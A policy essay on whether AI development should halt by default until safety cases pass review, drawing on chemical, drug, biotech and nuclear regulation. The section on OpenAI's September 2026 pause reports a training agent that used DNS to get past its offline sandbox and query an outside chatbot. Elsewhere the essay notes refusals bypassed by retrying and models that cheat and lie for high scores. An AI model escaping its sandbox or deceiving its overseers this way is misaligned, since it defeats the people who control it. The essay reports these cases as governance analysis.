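GAO found that by 1994 the EPA had reviewed the risks of about 2% of the 62,000 existing chemicals. Those reviews had taken roughly 15 years, so at that pace the whole list would have taken more than 700. In 1989 the agency banned most uses of asbestos, but two years later a federal appeals court overturned most of the ban, partly because the EPA had not shown that less burdensome measures would fail. EPA officials told GAO that the high legal standard generally discouraged them from trying to restrict existing chemicals. By 2013 the EPA had restricted five chemicals or groups of chemicals.

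Ordering tests was slow too, because the EPA needed three to five years to finalise a rule and companies needed another two to two and a half years to carry it out. In 2012 the agency chose 83 existing chemicals for assessment and started on seven. GAO expected the work to take at least ten years at that pace. In 2016 Congress set deadlines, beginning with ten chemicals, and required the EPA to make a formal decision on each new chemical before anyone could manufacture it. In 2023 GAO still warned that the agency would struggle to find the staff to meet those deadlines.

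Food Packaging Forum's *REACH* gives the principle of REACH, the European Union's 2007 chemicals law, as "no data, no market". A company that made or imported more than one tonne of a substance a year had to register it and document its properties. Existing chemicals could stay on sale until their registration deadlines, which came in stages. According to the law firm account Crowell & Moring's *The ECHA Expects Up to 70,000 Registrations of Little Known Chemicals*, companies had to register the most hazardous substances and those with the largest volumes by 2010, the next largest by 2013, and those of 1 to 100 tonnes a year by 2018.

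By the last deadline, companies had registered about 21,550 substances. The European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) had expected 30,000, according to ICIS's *Fewer chemicals registered than expected in EU as Reach passes final milestone* (2018). Some companies may have dropped a chemical because they did not want to pay for the data, or the forecast may have been too high. After 11 years, Europe had data on thousands of old chemicals, while the American agency was still choosing which ones to look at 36 years after its law passed.

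But a chemical can be registered under REACH without anyone having judged it safe. After the 2010 deadline, the agency had three months to check that each dossier was complete, and it granted registration to 20,175 of 20,723, according to ECHA (2011). Companies had to submit evidence or lose their market, but the authorities still had to look for dangers in it. An AI law could copy this first step with a small office that checks whether each safety case has all its parts. A developer could still keep a dangerous model in use by submitting a complete but bad case, so a reviewer would have to read the cases for the most capable models carefully, and soon.

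### Sixty years of reviewing old drugs

The 1962 American drug law required proof of effectiveness even for drugs that the FDA had approved since 1938 on evidence of safety alone, about 4,000 of which were still on sale. According to the FDA's *Celebrating 50 Years of Drug Regulations*, the agency hired the National Academy of Sciences in June 1966 to review them. Over three years, 30 panels of six experts evaluated about 3,400 formulations and 16,000 approved uses. They found only 12% of the drugs effective for everything their makers claimed.

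To act on the findings, the FDA then had to analyse more data, hold hearings and fight companies in court. It had finished 98% of the work by 1984 and concluded that about a third of the drugs were ineffective. Patients had kept buying many of those drugs for up to 22 years after Congress required companies to show that their drugs worked.

The last 2% is still unfinished. A drug may stay on the market while the FDA's proceeding on it is open, according to FDA's *Drug Efficacy Study Implementation (DESI)*, so the maker of a weak drug gains from every delay. The agency's most recent final decision, issued on 27 May 2026, was about a hormone combination whose docket number dates from 1976. Five proceedings remain open, including one on amphetamines.

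The drug review and REACH were both meant to examine old products without taking them all off the market. Under REACH, a European company that submitted nothing by the deadline had to stop selling, whereas an American drug company could keep selling until the government finished its review. An AI law that sets a deadline should therefore stop the use of any model whose developer misses it. If the developer submits on time but the review is slow, the model could stay in use with restrictions, such as no internet access, so that the developer still has a reason to want the review finished.

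Ten years would be far too long for AI. OpenAI cancelled the intended successor to GPT-6 Astra less than a month after releasing Astra, so a review at REACH's pace would mostly examine models that nobody used any more. Six months might be reasonable for models with the most dangerous capabilities and a year for the rest.

### Which changes reopen the case

A chemical on sale in 1976 is the same molecule today, but an AI model may keep its name while its developer trains it further, connects it to new tools or uses it to build another model. If the exemption is tied to the name, the developer can add almost any new capability to an old product without review.

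Drug law dealt with a similar problem by letting medicines from before 1962 stay on sale until the FDA reviewed them again, as long as nobody had substantially changed them, according to RAPS's *FDA looks to surge approach to complete DESI*. An AI law needs its own definition of a substantial change, and the table suggests one.

| Change | Why the old evidence may no longer apply |
|---|---|
| Further training beyond a set amount | The model may have new abilities or different aims |
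| New tools or wider access | The model can now reach things it could not reach before |
| Use in building a successor | Its faults can pass into the next model |
| Removal of a safeguard | The case may have depended on it |
| Publication of the weights | The developer can no longer monitor or withdraw the model |
| An incident or newly found flaw | An assumption in the case was false |

The law should require developers to count further training from the last safety case that a reviewer accepted. Suppose that a developer must return to the reviewer after adding 10% to the computation used to train the original model. If each update were measured only against the one before, five updates of 9% each would add 45% without triggering a review. The law should also require the case to be reopened if the model's score on a dangerous skill rises by more than a set margin, since a small amount of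 reinforcement learning can teach a model a great deal about one kind of task.

New tools can matter more than new training. A model that only answers questions in a chat window cannot break into a computer by itself. If a company gives the same model a web browser, a command line and an employee's password, most of the claims about what it can reach become false, even though its parameters have not changed.

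Using an exempt model to build its successor would extend the exemption to work the law was meant to restrict. OpenAI, for example, still hopes to train new models from the base model behind the cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. If a law exempted that base model because it already existed, the exemption should cover keeping and studying it, but training a new model from it should require a new safety case.

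Even if the developer does nothing, outsiders may write better software around a model or find ways past its refusals, so an exemption or an accepted case should expire. A year is a possible starting point, since Buhl and colleagues' sketch allows for about a year of gains from such work. REACH has a milder rule that companies must keep their dossiers up to date. The agency's director of registration, Musset, wrote in *10-year REACH registration journey now completed* that registration is "not a one-off exercise". The Sanders-Casar bill would go further and have its new agency monitor frontier systems throughout their life cycles, according to MeriTalk.

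### OpenAI's pause on models it was already using

OpenAI's 11-day stop in September 2026 shows how a flaw that staff find in one project can halt models that nobody has changed. On 20 September, an agent in training was trying to identify a blog post's author from a set of clues. It was supposed to see only a stored copy of the web. When its searches failed, it found that the system that translates website names into addresses could still reach the internet, and used that system to send questions to an outside chatbot. After a test question got a correct reply, it sent 18 more.

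The run should have stopped automatically but did not. Staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that its safety case had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would catch any attempt that succeeded.

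OpenAI then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models. It also paused inference with tools (any use of a finished model that lets it act through other software), which it defined broadly. Those models had not misbehaved in this incident, but they depended on the same network restrictions, so the flaw removed part of the reason for thinking that any of them was safe to use. The pause would last until the company had confirmed the repair and attacked its own system to look for other gaps.

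The halt seems to have applied to OpenAI's own use of its models and not to its customers'. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* reports that when the halt ended on 1 October, OpenAI described what it was restarting as reinforcement learning and internal inference. Use without tools could apparently continue as well. A law could similarly require a developer to switch off the functions that depend on a failed safeguard as soon as a flaw comes to light, while letting people keep using the model for other things.

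OpenAI could do this because the models ran on its own computers. It also abandoned the model that had got out, and will not resume its training.

### Once the weights are public

The developer of an open-weight model publishes the trained parameters, or weights, for anyone to download. According to PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier*, the Chinese company Moonshot did this in November 2026 with Kimi K3.1 Pro, and the French company Mistral did it with Mistral Large 4. Thousands of people may then hold copies, and no single company can switch them off.

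A developer that publishes a model's weights permanently loses the ability to detect misuse, ban users, improve the model's safeguards or withdraw it, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published in July. Before release, the developer can train the model to refuse harmful requests, but anyone with the weights can often remove that training easily. When DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, occasionally refused hacking tasks, AISI's testers got past the refusals by trying again a few times, without having to remove the training.

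Open-weight models also have benefits that closed models, which stay on their developers' servers, cannot match. Users can run an open model privately, adapt it to their work and be sure it won't change, and some safety research requires access to the weights. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, to help defend itself against an attack by OpenAI's agents, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

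A default-halt rule could require a stronger safety case for publishing a model's weights than for selling access to the same model. The case would be harder to make mostly because two arguments fail once the weights are public. A control argument fails because the developer can no longer monitor or withdraw the model, and a trustworthiness argument fails because anyone who downloads the model can train the good behaviour away. The developer would have to rely on an inability argument, that the model is unable to cause serious harm, and its red team would have to remove the model's refusals before testing it.

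The safety case for a downloadable model also has to hold for much longer than the case for a hosted one. Suppose a model has a 1 in 100,000 chance of contributing to a catastrophe in each month of use. If the developer hosts the model, notices a problem and withdraws it after three months, the total chance is about 3 in 100,000. If people go on using a downloaded copy for five years, the total is about 60 in 100,000, or 1 in 1,700. The monthly chance might fall as defenders adapt to the model, or rise as people build better software around it. A developer could reduce the uncertainty by selling access for several months first and publishing the weights only if that period went well.

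**Duties on people who host or modify models.** The largest open models need many expensive chips, so most people use them through a company that hosts them. A law could require hosts to watch for misuse, refuse to run versions without safeguards, and stop serving a model when a regulator orders it. This would restore some control over most use of these models, but not over people who run them on their own hardware. Epoch AI, a research institute that measures AI progress, estimated in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer graphics chips match the frontier within a year or less (*Open-weight models*).

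Duties on people who modify a model are harder to design. European Commission guidelines from 2025 treat a company that modifies a general-purpose model as its new provider if the modification takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original. Removing a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of that, so the threshold doesn't cover the change that matters most. A law could instead make anyone who removes a safeguard and shares the result responsible for a new safety case. Such a law would be hard to enforce against someone who posts files anonymously, but the websites that distribute the files are easier to find.

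An order to halt development cannot recover copies of models that developers have already published. In October Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, had published the fixes but not yet delivered them to users. A ban on GLM-5.3 would mostly stop law-abiding people from using it, while delivering fixes sooner after publishing them would protect users from attackers whether or not they obeyed the ban.

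This acceptance should apply only to models released before a fixed date, preferably the day lawmakers publish the bill. If the cutoff were the day the law took effect, developers who expected to fail the new test would have several months to publish their weights. Developers also should not be able to justify a new release by comparing it with the open models already available, because each release would make the next one easier to justify.

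### How far open models are behind

If a halt covered only closed models, open models could catch up. The halt would matter for longer if open models were further behind when it began or improved more slowly afterwards.

Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models were an average of four months behind the best models of any kind between 1 January and 28 May 2026, up from three months between January 2023 and October 2025. Its researchers combined scores on many tests into one index. For each day, they found the latest date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. When they required the open model's estimated score to be strictly higher than the closed one's, the gap was six months. They think even six months may be too low. Open models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers tune them more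 heavily to public ones, and closed companies do not always release their best models.

The gap seems larger on computer hacking. AISI tested GLM-5.2 on 70 short tasks, and it did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025, so open models had been catching up. But AISI did not assume that they would match the jump in hacking ability that two closed models made in April. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* placed GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind closed models.

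The newest estimates disagree. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) calculated on 3 December that Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and that Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 177 days behind. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported in November that the gap might grow to nine months. The United States had restricted renting advanced chips to Chinese companies, and American developers had made it harder to train rival models on their models' outputs. Several leading Chinese companies deny that they depend on training models this way.

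The next table uses these estimates to show how long open models would take to reach the frontier if it stopped advancing. The last column assumes, for illustration, that the halt would also slow open models' progress to half its usual speed.

| Estimate | Gap | Catch up at full speed | Catch up at half speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December, best open model | 3 months | 3 months | 6 months |
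| Epoch AI, January to May average | 4 months | 4 months | 8 months |
| Barry, October, hacking only | 6 to 7 months | 6 to 7 months | 12 to 14 months |
| Tom's Hardware, possible future gap | 9 months | 9 months | 18 months |

A halt on closed models alone would therefore delay more capable AI by between three months and a year and a half. The delay may be longer, because closed companies have stronger unreleased models and benchmarks may miss some of their lead. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that closed models are usually more robust than open ones with similar scores. On some tasks, however, the gap may already be gone. For example, Kimi K3.1 Pro beat GPT-6 Astra on a test of financial research.

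During this delay, software companies could use the closed models to find and repair flaws before attackers had equally capable open ones. But once it ended, the most capable models in the world would have the fewest safeguards. A six-week pause like Anthropic's would use up about a third of a four-month gap, so there is little reason to worry about a single short halt. A halt lasting years, however, would have to cover open models too.

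An American law restricting open models would have less effect than one might expect, because the strongest open models are Chinese. By Raschka's measure, they are about three months ahead of the best American one, and they would remain free to use if every American open model were removed. The law could still apply its conditions to American companies that host the Chinese models.

### Whether a stricter case protects large companies

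Critics can object that requiring a demanding safety case for open weights would leave the market to the companies that can afford to make one. Businesses and researchers would then depend on a few companies that could raise prices or change their models at will. A costly standard drives out small developers of any kind, but those who publish weights are especially vulnerable because anyone can host their models and keep part of the revenue. Interconnects expected Chinese open-weight developers to run into funding difficulties as early as late 2026 even without such a rule.

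European chemicals law gives the objection some support. The 2018 registration deadline covered the smallest quantities, and the agency expected more small businesses to register. Even so, small and medium-sized companies made only 16% of the registrations submitted for it in 2017, according to ECHA (2018). The cost may have kept small companies away, or large companies may just make most chemicals.

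REACH also suggests two answers. It left out substances below one tonne a year, and an AI law could likewise leave out models too weak to do serious harm, which would include most of what small developers publish. Companies that registered the same chemical also shared data, as ECHA's *REACH 2018 registration statistics* (2018) explains. Developers who build on the same open model could share one safety case for it, and each would then have to justify only its own changes.

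The objection still partly holds for the strongest models, because requiring a costly safety case would probably lead fewer companies to publish them. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, argues that open models help defenders, since a system that stops one attack can then stop millions. Papadatos, a critic quoted by The Next Web, called this overstated because a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week and a hospital can't. He thinks the industry should not publish dangerous capabilities at all.

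They disagree about models that could do serious harm if someone removed their safeguards. Testing for that costs a small developer nearly as much as a large one, and the harm would be nearly as great if the developer were wrong. A government worried about competition could pay for the tests. Companies with closed models currently bear the heavier burden, since The Next Web reported in August that the White House's voluntary testing framework did not cover open models.

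## Whether the rule is a permanent ban under another name

A short halt gives open models little time to catch up, but nobody can guarantee that a default halt will be short, because it lasts until a reviewer accepts a safety case. If nobody ever writes an acceptable one, the halt never ends, so critics call the rule a permanent ban under another name.

### A ban, an open-ended halt and a conditional halt

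A ban forbids an activity regardless of the evidence and ends only if lawmakers repeal it. An open-ended halt stops the activity for now but sets no conditions for resuming it. A conditional halt sets requirements that a developer must meet to continue.

The Sanders-Casar bill's rule on superintelligence is a ban. Anthropic's delay to its next pretraining run is closer to an open-ended halt, because it lasts until the company is satisfied and, as Tech Trenches complains, the company decides what "satisfied" means. A default-halt rule is a conditional halt, but it can turn into either of the others. If nobody can meet the condition, the rule has the same effect as a ban. If the reviewer asks for more whenever a developer gets close, the rule becomes an open-ended halt, even though the law has not changed.

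### The argument that the halt would never end

The objection dates back at least to a 2023 online debate in which Wasil proposed requiring developers to show beyond reasonable doubt that their models are safe. One participant called this a ban on AI development. Wasil replied that the two seemed quite different to him. The participant answered that if a government enforced the proposal as written, "it will in fact be a full ban on AI development", because nobody knew what a proof of safety would look like. The participant also asked whether any existing AI system could pass. Wasil had given an example of sufficient evidence, which was understanding all or nearly all of how a model makes its decisions. Nobody can do this for a frontier model even now.

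The same participant thought a looser version of the rule would not ban AI but might have little to do with safety. Developers might have to send a government office a 6,000-page "proof" that only companies with compliance departments could produce, or they might have to show something narrow, such as that the model never uses a racial slur.

Matthew Barnett developed the objection at length in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023). He estimated a 10% to 50% chance that society would hold back advanced AI for more than ten years with no fixed end date. Governments might do this openly, extend a halt they had meant to be temporary, or write rules so strict that they amounted to a ban.

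The full argument is that the halt never ends, because nobody can now show that a frontier model is safe, and the evidence that would show it comes only from building such models, which the rule forbids. Officials also have no reason to relax the standard, the argument goes, because they take the blame if they approve a harmful model but not if they block a beneficial one.

### Whether anyone could pass

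The claim that nobody can pass is strongest for strict standards and very capable models. Barnett doubted that companies could prove their systems safe within decades, or perhaps centuries, because the main worry is a model that hides its intentions even under close examination. Three years later, Christiano (2026), a former head of safety at the US government's main AI agency, took a similar view of the present in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*. He argued that training produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat and lie to get them, and that no available remedy is reliable yet.

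Hardly anyone who wants a default-halt rule wants literal proof of safety. In The Cognitive Revolution's recorded debate *Superintelligence* (2025), Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, pointed out that the FAA does not ask manufacturers to prove that their aircraft will not crash. It asks for specific statements about the parts, such as that the metal in a turbine meets a technical standard. His opponent was Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, which organised the Statement on Superintelligence. Tegmark agreed, but added that the company should also have to show how often the whole aircraft would fail.

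Unlike a ban, a rule with several gates would stop some projects and let others through. Developers can already support narrow safety claims about an isolated run, though not about releasing a much more capable model. Critics are right that a gate works as a ban if it demands a very low risk of catastrophe from the most capable models, and a legislature that set only such gates would ban those models for the time being.

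Ball was also partly right to argue that researchers cannot find out whether superintelligence is safe by speculating, and that they have to build at least large parts of it and study them in a constrained setting. Evidence from smaller or partly trained models helps, but it does not cover the next model's new abilities.

Drug regulation has the same circular problem, since a company cannot show that a drug is safe without giving it to people. American law handles this with two defaults. A company may start a small trial 30 days after sending its plans to the FDA unless the agency objects, but it may not sell the drug until the agency approves it. An AI law could likewise let developers train and test models in strict isolation unless a reviewer objected, and forbid any wider use until the reviewer had accepted a safety case. This works as long as the isolated training is not itself the main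 danger. If a model might escape from isolation, developers would also need a safety case for training and testing it there.

Ball also feared that a ban would give one officially approved group a monopoly on the experiments. Drug law avoids this by letting any company apply to run a trial. An AI law could do the same, though few companies could afford the isolation.

### What officials take the blame for

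Alexander Schmidt, then head of the FDA, said in 1974 that he could not find any case in which a congressional committee had investigated the agency for failing to approve a drug. Committees had criticised its approvals so often that his staff could not count the hearings.

In the earlier example, a catastrophe would kill a billion people and a year's halt would lead to 100,000 deaths, so a reviewer should let work continue if the chance of catastrophe is below 1 in 10,000. Now suppose the public blames the reviewer for every death in a catastrophe but for only one in 50 of the deaths from delay. A reviewer who cares only about blame would treat the halt as if it killed 2,000 people and would stop any work with a risk above 1 in 500,000, a standard 50 times stricter than the one that saves the most lives.

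The people harmed by a halt are usually hard to identify. Amodei wrote in September that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If a regulator had delayed that cure, his family would have had no reason to connect his death to a decision about a laboratory they had never heard of.

Sometimes, though, the victims of delay know who they are. In October 1988 AIDS activists surrounded the FDA's headquarters to demand faster access to experimental drugs, and in 1992 the agency adopted a faster approval process for drugs that treat serious diseases. The same year Congress let it charge companies fees to hire more reviewers, in exchange for meeting targets for review speed. The median time to approve a new drug fell from nearly two years in 1993 to about one year in 1999. Officials respond to whoever complains, and frontier AI companies, worth about a trillion dollars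 each, can complain more effectively than patients could in 1988.

Westover predicts the opposite failure for that reason. He expects safety cases to be confusing and controversial, and the pressure to continue AI development to be intense, so he thinks reviewers will probably approve dangerous models and misleadingly certify them as safe. This resembles the 2023 participant's prediction about loose enforcement. The same law could produce both failures if an election replaced a strict reviewer with a lenient one.

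A halt could also outlast its original purpose because other groups find it useful. Barnett thought people who feared for their jobs might support a pause and keep it going. Ball expected established industries to do the same, perhaps by getting lawmakers to require that a model cause no job losses. Hardly any useful model could meet that condition, however safe. A law that lists the harms a safety case must cover, and lets only the legislature add to the list, would make it harder to extend a halt for other purposes.

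### Gene splicing, 1974 to 1976

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and grow the result in bacteria, a technique called recombinant DNA. In July 1974 eleven scientists, led by Paul Berg of Stanford, published a letter asking researchers everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, and the other would give them DNA from animal viruses, including ones that cause cancer. They wanted these experiments to wait until someone had evaluated the hazards better or found ways to stop the organisms spreading. They also asked for a conference on what to do next.

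About 140 scientists met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975. Although they did not know how dangerous the experiments were, they agreed to match the precautions to a rough estimate of the danger and to keep forbidding a few experiments that seemed too risky under any precautions. In June 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned this agreement into guidelines with four levels of laboratory containment. The strictest period therefore lasted about seven months, and official rules followed nearly two years after the letter.

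Biologists then gathered evidence under containment. Some bred a weakened strain of bacteria that was unlikely to survive outside the laboratory. Others, working in a high-security facility, put DNA from a mouse virus into bacteria and fed the bacteria to mice, which did not catch the virus. The NIH began relaxing its guidelines in the late 1970s, and in 1982 the FDA approved human insulin made by modified bacteria.

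The moratorium on recombinant DNA research is the best historical precedent for a halt that ends. It bears on the claim that evidence of safety can come only from the work a halt forbids, because the biologists resumed without first proving the work safe. They did it under conditions where a mistake would do less harm. But their case was easier. They had imposed the halt on themselves and wanted to end it, and bacteria do not look for ways out of a laboratory, as an AI system might. Most importantly, the evidence was reassuring. If the mice in the safety tests had fallen ill, the restrictions would rightly have lasted much longer.

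### Genetically modified crops, 1998 to 2004

Europe stopped approving new genetically modified crops after October 1998, though the halt was never official. In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would not agree to any more approvals until the EU updated its rules on labelling and tracing the products, according to the National Agricultural Law Center, an American research centre. Howse and Horn (2009), in *European Communities*, describe the halt as a political decision by member states to approve nothing until a more rigorous system was in place.

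The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 2003 that Europe had a moratorium on approving biotech products. European officials denied this, according to the U.S. Trade Representative's account of the case, *Measures Affecting the Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products*. In September 2006 a WTO panel found that the moratorium had lasted from June 1999 to August 2003 and had caused undue delay. *Decision on EU biotech strengthens WTO rules based system*, by Global Farmer Network, a group that supports biotech crops, counts undue delays on 24 of 27 products.

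The panel objected to the delay but left governments free to be strict. The Oakland Institute's *Summary of the conclusions and recommendations*, from the other side of the argument, pointed out after the interim ruling that a country could still adopt strict laws and reject a particular crop. An applicant could therefore win a case about delay without the judges deciding whether the crop was safe.

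The halt had ended by the time of the ruling. The new labelling rules took effect in April 2004, and the next month the European Commission approved a genetically modified sweetcorn for sale as food, five and a half years after approvals had stopped. *WTO reiterates ruling against EU's defacto GM moratorium*, an article from the EU's research news service, CORDIS, reported ten decisions since the case began and more than 30 applications under review. American industry groups put their losses at $300 million a year, though they had an incentive to give a high figure.

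The halt never really ended for planting the crops, as opposed to importing them. In the two decades after 2004, the Commission approved only one new modified crop for European farmers to grow, a potato for making starch, and a court annulled that approval in 2013. Since 2015, member states have been able to ban cultivation on their own territory without disputing the safety evidence, and more than half did so within months.

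The governments met their own condition by passing the labelling rules. But much of the opposition had little to do with labels or even safety. The WTO panel found that six countries had banned crops that the EU had already approved, without basing the bans on proper risk assessments. A safety case can end a halt only if the halt is based on doubts about safety.

### American reactors after 1975

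Barnett uses American nuclear power as his example of regulation that works as a ban. Building a reactor has remained legal, but the country's nuclear capacity has been roughly flat since 1990. He attributes this partly to regulators who could add restrictions without any obvious limit.

The dates seem to support him. The NRC took over licensing in January 1975. Utilities ordered about 40 reactors in 1973 and 28 in 1974, but only four in 1975. They ordered nine more by the end of 1978, then none for about 30 years, and they eventually cancelled all 13 ordered from 1975 to 1978. The first reactor to go from application to operation under the NRC, Vogtle 3 in Georgia, began commercial service in 2023.

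But orders fell by about 85% in the NRC's first year, before it had written many new rules. A better explanation is that utilities had ordered far more plants than they needed. Electricity use grew by about 7% a year until the 1973 oil crisis, and less than half as fast afterwards. Interest rates also rose, which hurts reactors more than other power stations because most of a reactor's cost comes before it produces any power. The accident at Three Mile Island, which many people blame for the collapse, did not happen until March 1979.

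Regulation probably did more damage to the plants already under construction. The physicist Bernard Cohen, in *The Nuclear Energy Option* (1990), estimated that increasingly strict rules had quadrupled the cost of a plant, after adjusting for inflation. Builders sometimes had to tear out finished work to meet a new requirement. Eash-Gates and colleagues (2020), in the journal *Joule*, attribute less of the increase in construction costs to regulation. They found that more than half of the increase between 1976 and 1987 came from indirect expenses such as supervising workers. Some of that supervision was a response to safety rules, so the two explanations overlap.

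A later episode shows that economics can keep reactors from being built even after the regulator has approved them. Between 2012 and 2018 the NRC licensed 14 new reactors. Their owners finished two, both at Vogtle, for more than twice the original estimate. They abandoned two others in South Carolina during construction and never seriously started the remaining ten, mainly because natural gas had become cheap.

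Licensing helps to explain why American reactors became so expensive, but their history does not show that a licensing rule must end an industry. AI developers have a large advantage over the utilities of 1975, because demand for their product is growing quickly. The unfinished plants should still worry them, because a company that spends a billion dollars on meeting a standard and then learns that the standard has changed may not try again.

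### Why some halts ended

The table adds two cases that Barnett mentions. One is the American government's pause on funding "gain-of-function" research, which makes viruses more dangerous in order to study them. The other is Germany's shutdown of its oldest reactors after the Fukushima accident.

| Halt | Began | Who could end it | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some recombinant DNA experiments | July 1974 | The scientists who had asked for it, then the NIH | Containment rules replaced it within two years |
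| EU approvals of modified crops | October 1998 | EU governments | Imports resumed in 2004, but planting hardly did |
| Gain-of-function funding | October 2014 | The American government | A review process replaced it in December 2017 |
| Germany's oldest reactors | March 2011 | The German government | A three-month halt became a law to close every reactor, and the last ones shut in 2023 |
| American reactor building | No formal halt | The NRC and the utilities | Licences remained available, but few companies wanted them |

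The DNA and gain-of-function halts ended when someone wrote rules that allowed the work with precautions. In both cases the people who could lift the halt were in regular contact with scientists who wanted to resume. In Germany and in European farming, many of the governments concerned did not want the activity to resume at all. Germany's halt had an end date, while Berg's letter, which called for the DNA halt, did not. These cases are too few to settle much, but they suggest that whether a halt ends depends more on the wishes of those who can lift it than on whether it has a stated end.

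Governments can also reimpose a halt after it ends. In May 2025, a presidential order again stopped funding for dangerous gain-of-function research until officials wrote a stricter policy.

Barnett's examples of lasting prohibitions include human cloning and above-ground nuclear testing. The testing example is weaker than he implies. The 1958 moratorium collapsed in 1961, when the Soviet Union resumed tests, and the 1963 treaty left underground tests legal, so the nuclear powers could keep developing weapons. As for cloning, few people badly want to clone a human being. Prohibitions seem to last when people have little desire to break them or have another way to get what they want. Neither is true of frontier AI, so a halt on it would face constant pressure to end.

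### Whether a permanent halt could hold

The same pressure makes a permanent halt hard to enforce. Barnett compares halting AI to getting rid of tax havens. Governments broadly want to get rid of them, but any one country gains by staying a haven. A country that built advanced AI while the others held back would gain far more.

He also expected the cost of breaking a ban to fall. By one estimate of how much computation a human brain performs, developers might eventually train human-level AI with about 10^24 FLOP, which cost around $1 million in 2023. Suppose that governments managed to raise the price of computing elevenfold. Because the price has halved every two to three years, it would return to its old level in seven to ten years. If better algorithms also halved the computation needed every nine months, the estimate Barnett cites for image recognition, the effect would wear off in about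 two years. (A halt would probably slow the algorithms too, if leading companies had to stop publishing and experimenting.)

Barnett concluded that only something like a global police state could keep a pause going for more than a few decades. *Deconfusing Pauses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, is more optimistic. It accepts that enforcement would have to be much stronger than international law now allows and reach private companies as well as states. But it argues that the great powers could build an institution capable of this if they took the danger seriously enough, perhaps using narrow AI systems for monitoring.

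These difficulties weaken the claim that a default-halt rule in one country is a permanent ban on AI. At most, it bans that country's AI until someone elsewhere builds the forbidden system. This does little to help the rule's supporters, because an opponent can fairly say that the rule might do its own country great harm for decades and still not prevent the catastrophe. But an opponent cannot consistently claim both that the halt will last forever and that it is bound to collapse.

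### Building in a way out

Supporters of default-halt rules have several ways to make it more likely that a halt can end.

The regulator should publish its standard before anyone applies, by describing a safety case that would pass, including the tests and the scores. The 2023 participant's question about existing systems is a good check on the draft. If the regulator can name a model that would pass today, the rule is not a ban on everything. If it can also say what is missing from the case for a stronger model, developers know what to work on. A regulator that can do neither should admit that, for now, it is proposing a ban. The regulator should also have to explain any later change to the standard.

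A halt should exempt safety research, because stopping work on how to test and control models would remove the most likely way of ending the halt. Anthropic's 14-day wait exempts work on alignment, security and safety, but Tech Trenches notes that the company decides for itself what counts. Safety research is hard to separate from other research, since a method that makes models follow instructions better also makes them more useful. The NIH's 1976 guidelines used a cruder limit: without special approval, nobody could grow more than ten litres of bacteria carrying DNA known to make harmful products. An AI law could cap the computing power of exempt experiments and require isolation, whatever their purpose. The cap would have to be high enough for researchers to study models that show the worrying behaviour, and those may be large.

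Reviewers should have deadlines. If they miss one, a court should order them to decide, but the application should not be approved automatically. Applicants for crop approval in Europe had no such quick remedy. Their governments had to bring a trade case, and the panel took three years to rule on a delay that had already lasted almost five.

Developers should be able to appeal the agency's decisions in court. A court is poorly placed to judge whether monitors would catch a deceptive model, but it can judge whether the agency gave reasons, applied its published standard and treated companies alike. Equal treatment matters because Westover expects reviewers with no principled method to favour some companies over others. Appeals help a developer who has met the standard, but they will not end the halt if nobody can meet it.

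A **sunset clause** guarantees that the law will expire on a set date unless the legislature renews it. But if the evidence is still inconclusive on that date, work resumes anyway, and the rule was only a long delay. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* (2023) makes a similar complaint about the six-month pause that thousands of people had called for in an open letter that year. Most people thought companies would need more than six months to prepare their next big model anyway, and when the pause ended the world would be roughly where it started, or worse off.

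A temporary ban can expire while the evidence on its effects is still inconclusive. In 1994 the US Congress banned the sale of certain assault weapons for ten years. A 2004 study for the Justice Department found that it was still too early to judge the ban's effect on crime, and Congress let the ban expire that year.

Legislators could instead require a new vote to keep the halt, preceded by a public report on what researchers have learned. Something like this worked in Cambridge, Massachusetts. In July 1976 its city council asked for a three-month halt on the riskier DNA experiments. It extended the halt once while a panel of residents questioned scientists on both sides, and in February 1977 it let the work go ahead with a few extra precautions. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes the same principle for emergency stops inside a single AI project. Any member of the technical staff could stop a training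 run at once, but longer stops would need approval from more senior people. That suits a halt that began with one person's suspicion. Before a checkpoint, however, she wants a full safety case, and the project could proceed only if a supermajority of the board approved.

The report before each vote should help legislators judge whether the condition can be met. Suppose they initially think it equally likely that researchers have a 20% or a 1% chance each year of finding an acceptable way to show safety. If five years pass without success, the 1% estimate is about 74% likely to be the right one, and after ten such years it is 89% likely. By then legislators should probably stop calling the law a conditional halt and debate it openly as a ban. Researchers' partial results would let them judge much sooner whether the condition can be met than waiting for a success would.

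Another obstacle to restarting is that chips get cheaper during a halt. A company that resumed after five years could train a model with perhaps four times as much computation for the same money, and AI might improve very suddenly. Barnett thought that a government that foresaw this jump would keep postponing the restart. The government could avoid the jump by limiting how much each new run may exceed the last, as gates between successive levels of capability already do.

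### If nobody can show that it is safe

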